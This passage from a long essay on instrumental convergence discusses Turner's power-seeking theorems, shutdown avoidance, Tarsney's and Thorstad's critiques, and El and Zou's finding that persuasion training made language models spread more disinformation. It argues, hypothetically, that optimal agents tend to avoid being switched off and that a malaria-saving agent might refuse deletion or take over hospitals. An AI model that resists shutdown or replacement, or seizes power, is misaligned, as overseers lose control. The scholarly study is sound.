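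The two arguments are about different motives, so both can be right. Carl, the farmer who likes being armed, wants power for its own sake. Anna arms only to protect her farm, as Hobbes thought contented people would. Pinker's argument is a reason to doubt that machines will be like Carl, and Omohundro's is a reason to expect them to behave more like Anna. If we gave the chess robot as much computing power as it could use and guaranteed the supply, it should stop trying to get more, whereas Carl would keep seeking more power.

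Neither argument gives us much reason to expect artificial agents to desire superiority. The chess robot wants to beat its opponents at chess, because that is its task, but it has no reason to mind if another robot is richer or more famous, unless that robot uses its money to outbid the chess robot for computers.

Pinker also responds to the fear that a machine might pursue a harmless goal by terrible means. He doubts that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He adds that balancing conflicting goals, and working out what someone means by an instruction, are part of intelligence. Omohundro could accept that careful designers might counteract the drives, so he and Pinker disagree mainly about how difficult this would be. But Pinker's second point fits badly with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation,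 because a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, as a confidence trickster does with his victims.

A machine might also come to want a means for its own sake. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that an agent trained to open chests with keys had also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests, rather like Mill's miser with money. An agent that found power useful throughout its training might similarly end up seeking power it has no use for. The example shows that a means can become a goal in a simple system, but not how likely this is in an advanced one.

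### Four end states behind two doors

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A reward function specifies how much reward each state gives, and so represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

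POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward the agent would get from state *s* by following the best possible plan, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer affect it. E means the average over reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step, so that power does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

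Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first door opens into a room that leads to one end state, and the second opens into a room that leads to three. Once the agent enters an end state, it stays there forever and receives that state's value at every step. Nothing else has value. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the four values independently, each with an equal chance of falling anywhere between 0 and 1.

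From either room, the best total is γ / (1 − γ) times the value of the best end state the agent can reach. The fraction in the definition cancels this factor, so the power of the room is just the average value of that best end state:

- Behind the first door there is only one value, which averages 1/2.
- Behind the second door the agent can take the highest of three values, which averages 3/4.

The second room therefore gives the agent more power. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the second door. An agent with unknown goals will therefore choose that door with probability 3/4, even though it does not value having options for their own sake.

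The probability doesn't depend on how we drew the values. Any four different values can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the highest value is behind the first door in 6 of them and behind the second in 18. Turner and colleagues use such rearrangements to explain what they mean by "most" reward functions.

Now suppose that the end state behind the first door is being switched off, and that a thousand end states are behind the second. The best one is behind the second door with probability 1000/1001. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in many environments, agents that maximise their average reward will tend to avoid being shut down. In one example, they keep the rules of movement from the video game Pac-Man but vary the rewards. Staying alive is still the better choice under most reward functions, because a dead player can't reach any other end state.

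More power isn't always better, however. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often. A long corridor to three rooms and a short cut to only two of them give the same numbers. The corridor gives more power, but a very slightly impatient agent will take the short cut unless its favourite room is the one the short cut doesn't reach, which happens about one time in three.

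The theorems also concern agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, criticized LeCun, Russell and the others for not discussing how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it. The example of the doors gives only the first of these probabilities.

### When one option gives more power than another

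In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how far this reasoning extends if we assume less about the agent and its situation. He counts an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome.

If one option allows an agent to do everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the first. If the first option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as a large sum of money roughly does, such an agent is almost certain to prefer it and will even take some risk to get it.

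But most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, they work like this:

- A *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome. The other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
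- A *boost* lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2. The other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

One agent is easy to please because it values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. The other is hard to please because it values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. The table shows how much value each can expect.

| Agent | With a veto | With a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
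| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto and the other prefers the boost. If we don't know which kind of agent we have built, knowing that it will seek power doesn't help, because we can't say which option gives it more power.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. It is worth 1 to both agents, and no alternative can be worth more to either. Tarsney adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about agents that have a good chance of getting such power.

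Even then, how much an agent will risk depends on what it already has. Suppose a failed attempt to seize absolute power leaves an agent with nothing. The hard-to-please agent can expect 1/2 from a boost, so it will make the attempt if the chance of success is more than 1/2. If the easy-to-please agent has a veto, it already gets everything it wants, so it will not take any risk.

Tarsney thinks we may learn little from the theory about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous. Madison wanted to put politicians in much the same position.

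An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that if any one suggested a topping, the rest would agree. Each has absolute power over the pizza, so Hobbes's claim in the *Elements* that power is the excess of one person's power over another's does not apply to them. It applies better when people want different toppings and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others, and Turner and colleagues have no theorem about this either.

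### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

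The philosopher Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often establish the first claim and then assume the others. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want some money or influence want to rule the world.

He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. One is that an agent might resist being switched off without trying to disempower humanity.

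Another problem is that the argument would make the danger too easy to remove. Suppose we replace the single end state behind the first door with ten harmless ones, in which the agent counts different kinds of sheep. The second door still leads to three. By the same reasoning, the best end state is now behind the first door with probability 10/13, so most agents should choose that door. A sensible agent would probably regard all ten states as much the same. But then we can't treat their values as independent, and we should also doubt whether we can learn much about shutdown by counting end states.

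His last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Thinking of fifty other crimes he could commit against her wouldn't make that more likely. The same may be true of an agent that learns its values from reasonably good training.

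A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that the theorems cover everything an agent cares about, including any scruples it has. Robbing the bank would get Thorstad money, but it would be a bad way to get what he wants overall. So the example shows that decent values can make some routes to power unattractive, but not what an agent without those values would do. And an agent could do something terrible without being, in Thorstad's words, "utterly unconcerned" about humanity, if it cared about people less than it cared about what the power would bring.

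Tarsney, answering an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, adds that we don't need proof to have reason to worry. A 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough. But he admits he has not shown that the goals of real agents will be anything like random.

The main remaining disagreement is about what values training produces. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also thinks that a system trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely than a simple one to collect keys and ignore chests.

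The model's answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do while working alone on a long task, when nobody had asked it a moral question. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the third claim. His own case for optimism depends on how well training works, which we can't learn from the theorems or from a single conversation.

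### Why a maximiser need not be self-interested

Tarsney and many others assume that an agent maximises expected utility. Utility here is a number that represents how highly the agent ranks an outcome, although the word suggests a benefit to whoever has it. The agent can rank outcomes by anything at all, so maximising expected utility does not make it an egoist. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power in Turner's sense to benefit humanity or save the whales. Calling that agent self-interested because the utility is its own would repeat the mistake of calling every desire selfish because somebody has it.

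Suppose that one agent ranks outcomes only by how many people survive malaria, and another only by how long it continues to exist. Both will ordinarily resist being switched off, the first because it can't save anyone if it isn't running. Now suppose we offer to delete each agent and give its computers to a program that is better at preventing malaria deaths. The malaria agent would save 900 lives if it carried on, and the new program would save 1,000. To maximise expected utility, the malaria agent should accept the offer and the other agent should refuse it.

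But a refusal would not prove that an agent was self-interested. Self-Aware Systems points out that a system will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. If the malaria agent gives the new program a 15 per cent chance of abandoning the work and saving nobody, it expects the replacement to save only 850 lives and should carry on itself.

An unselfish agent can still be dangerous. The malaria agent might take over a country's hospitals and divert all their money to mosquito nets, without wanting to enjoy the power or keep it once malaria was gone.

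### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training language models to win over an audience. They used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and writing social media posts about the news.

For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 people, who each gave their thoughts on both messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model on the message that the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict those thoughts.

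They then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and used another language model to check for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second version of the training. A model no better than the original would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Model and task | Contests won against the original | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
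|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, the model became less honest as it became more persuasive, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A social media post said 80 people had died in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled.

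The results varied, though. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning hardly any more contests. Some of the increases were also small. Llama misrepresented about three more products per thousand after training. The simulated audience seems to have reflected human preferences reasonably well in the one case El and Zou checked. Human judges preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

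The findings are a problem for the comparison with domestication. The simulated customers and voters chose the more appealing message, which was often enough to produce dishonesty even though nobody was breeding for it. Companies that want their products to sell might also select for dishonesty without noticing.

These results are not evidence that the models wanted to be superior to anyone. A model wrote each sales pitch from the product description, without seeing the competing pitch. The audience then chose between the pitches, and training made the model more likely to write the kind of message that had won. This explains the results without supposing that the model had a rival in mind. By contrast, the people who paid to improve their rank in Charness's experiment earned nothing by it.

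Training could still produce a desire for rank. If developers rewarded an agent only for outselling its rivals, it might come to want to be ahead for its own sake. We could test for this by telling the trained agent that its task is now to sell as much as possible, then letting it choose between selling 60 items while its rival sells 80 and selling 50 while its rival sells 30. An agent that wants only to do the new task will choose to sell 60. If the trained agent understands the instruction and gains nothing else by selling 50, but keeps choosing to do so, it probably wants to be ahead.
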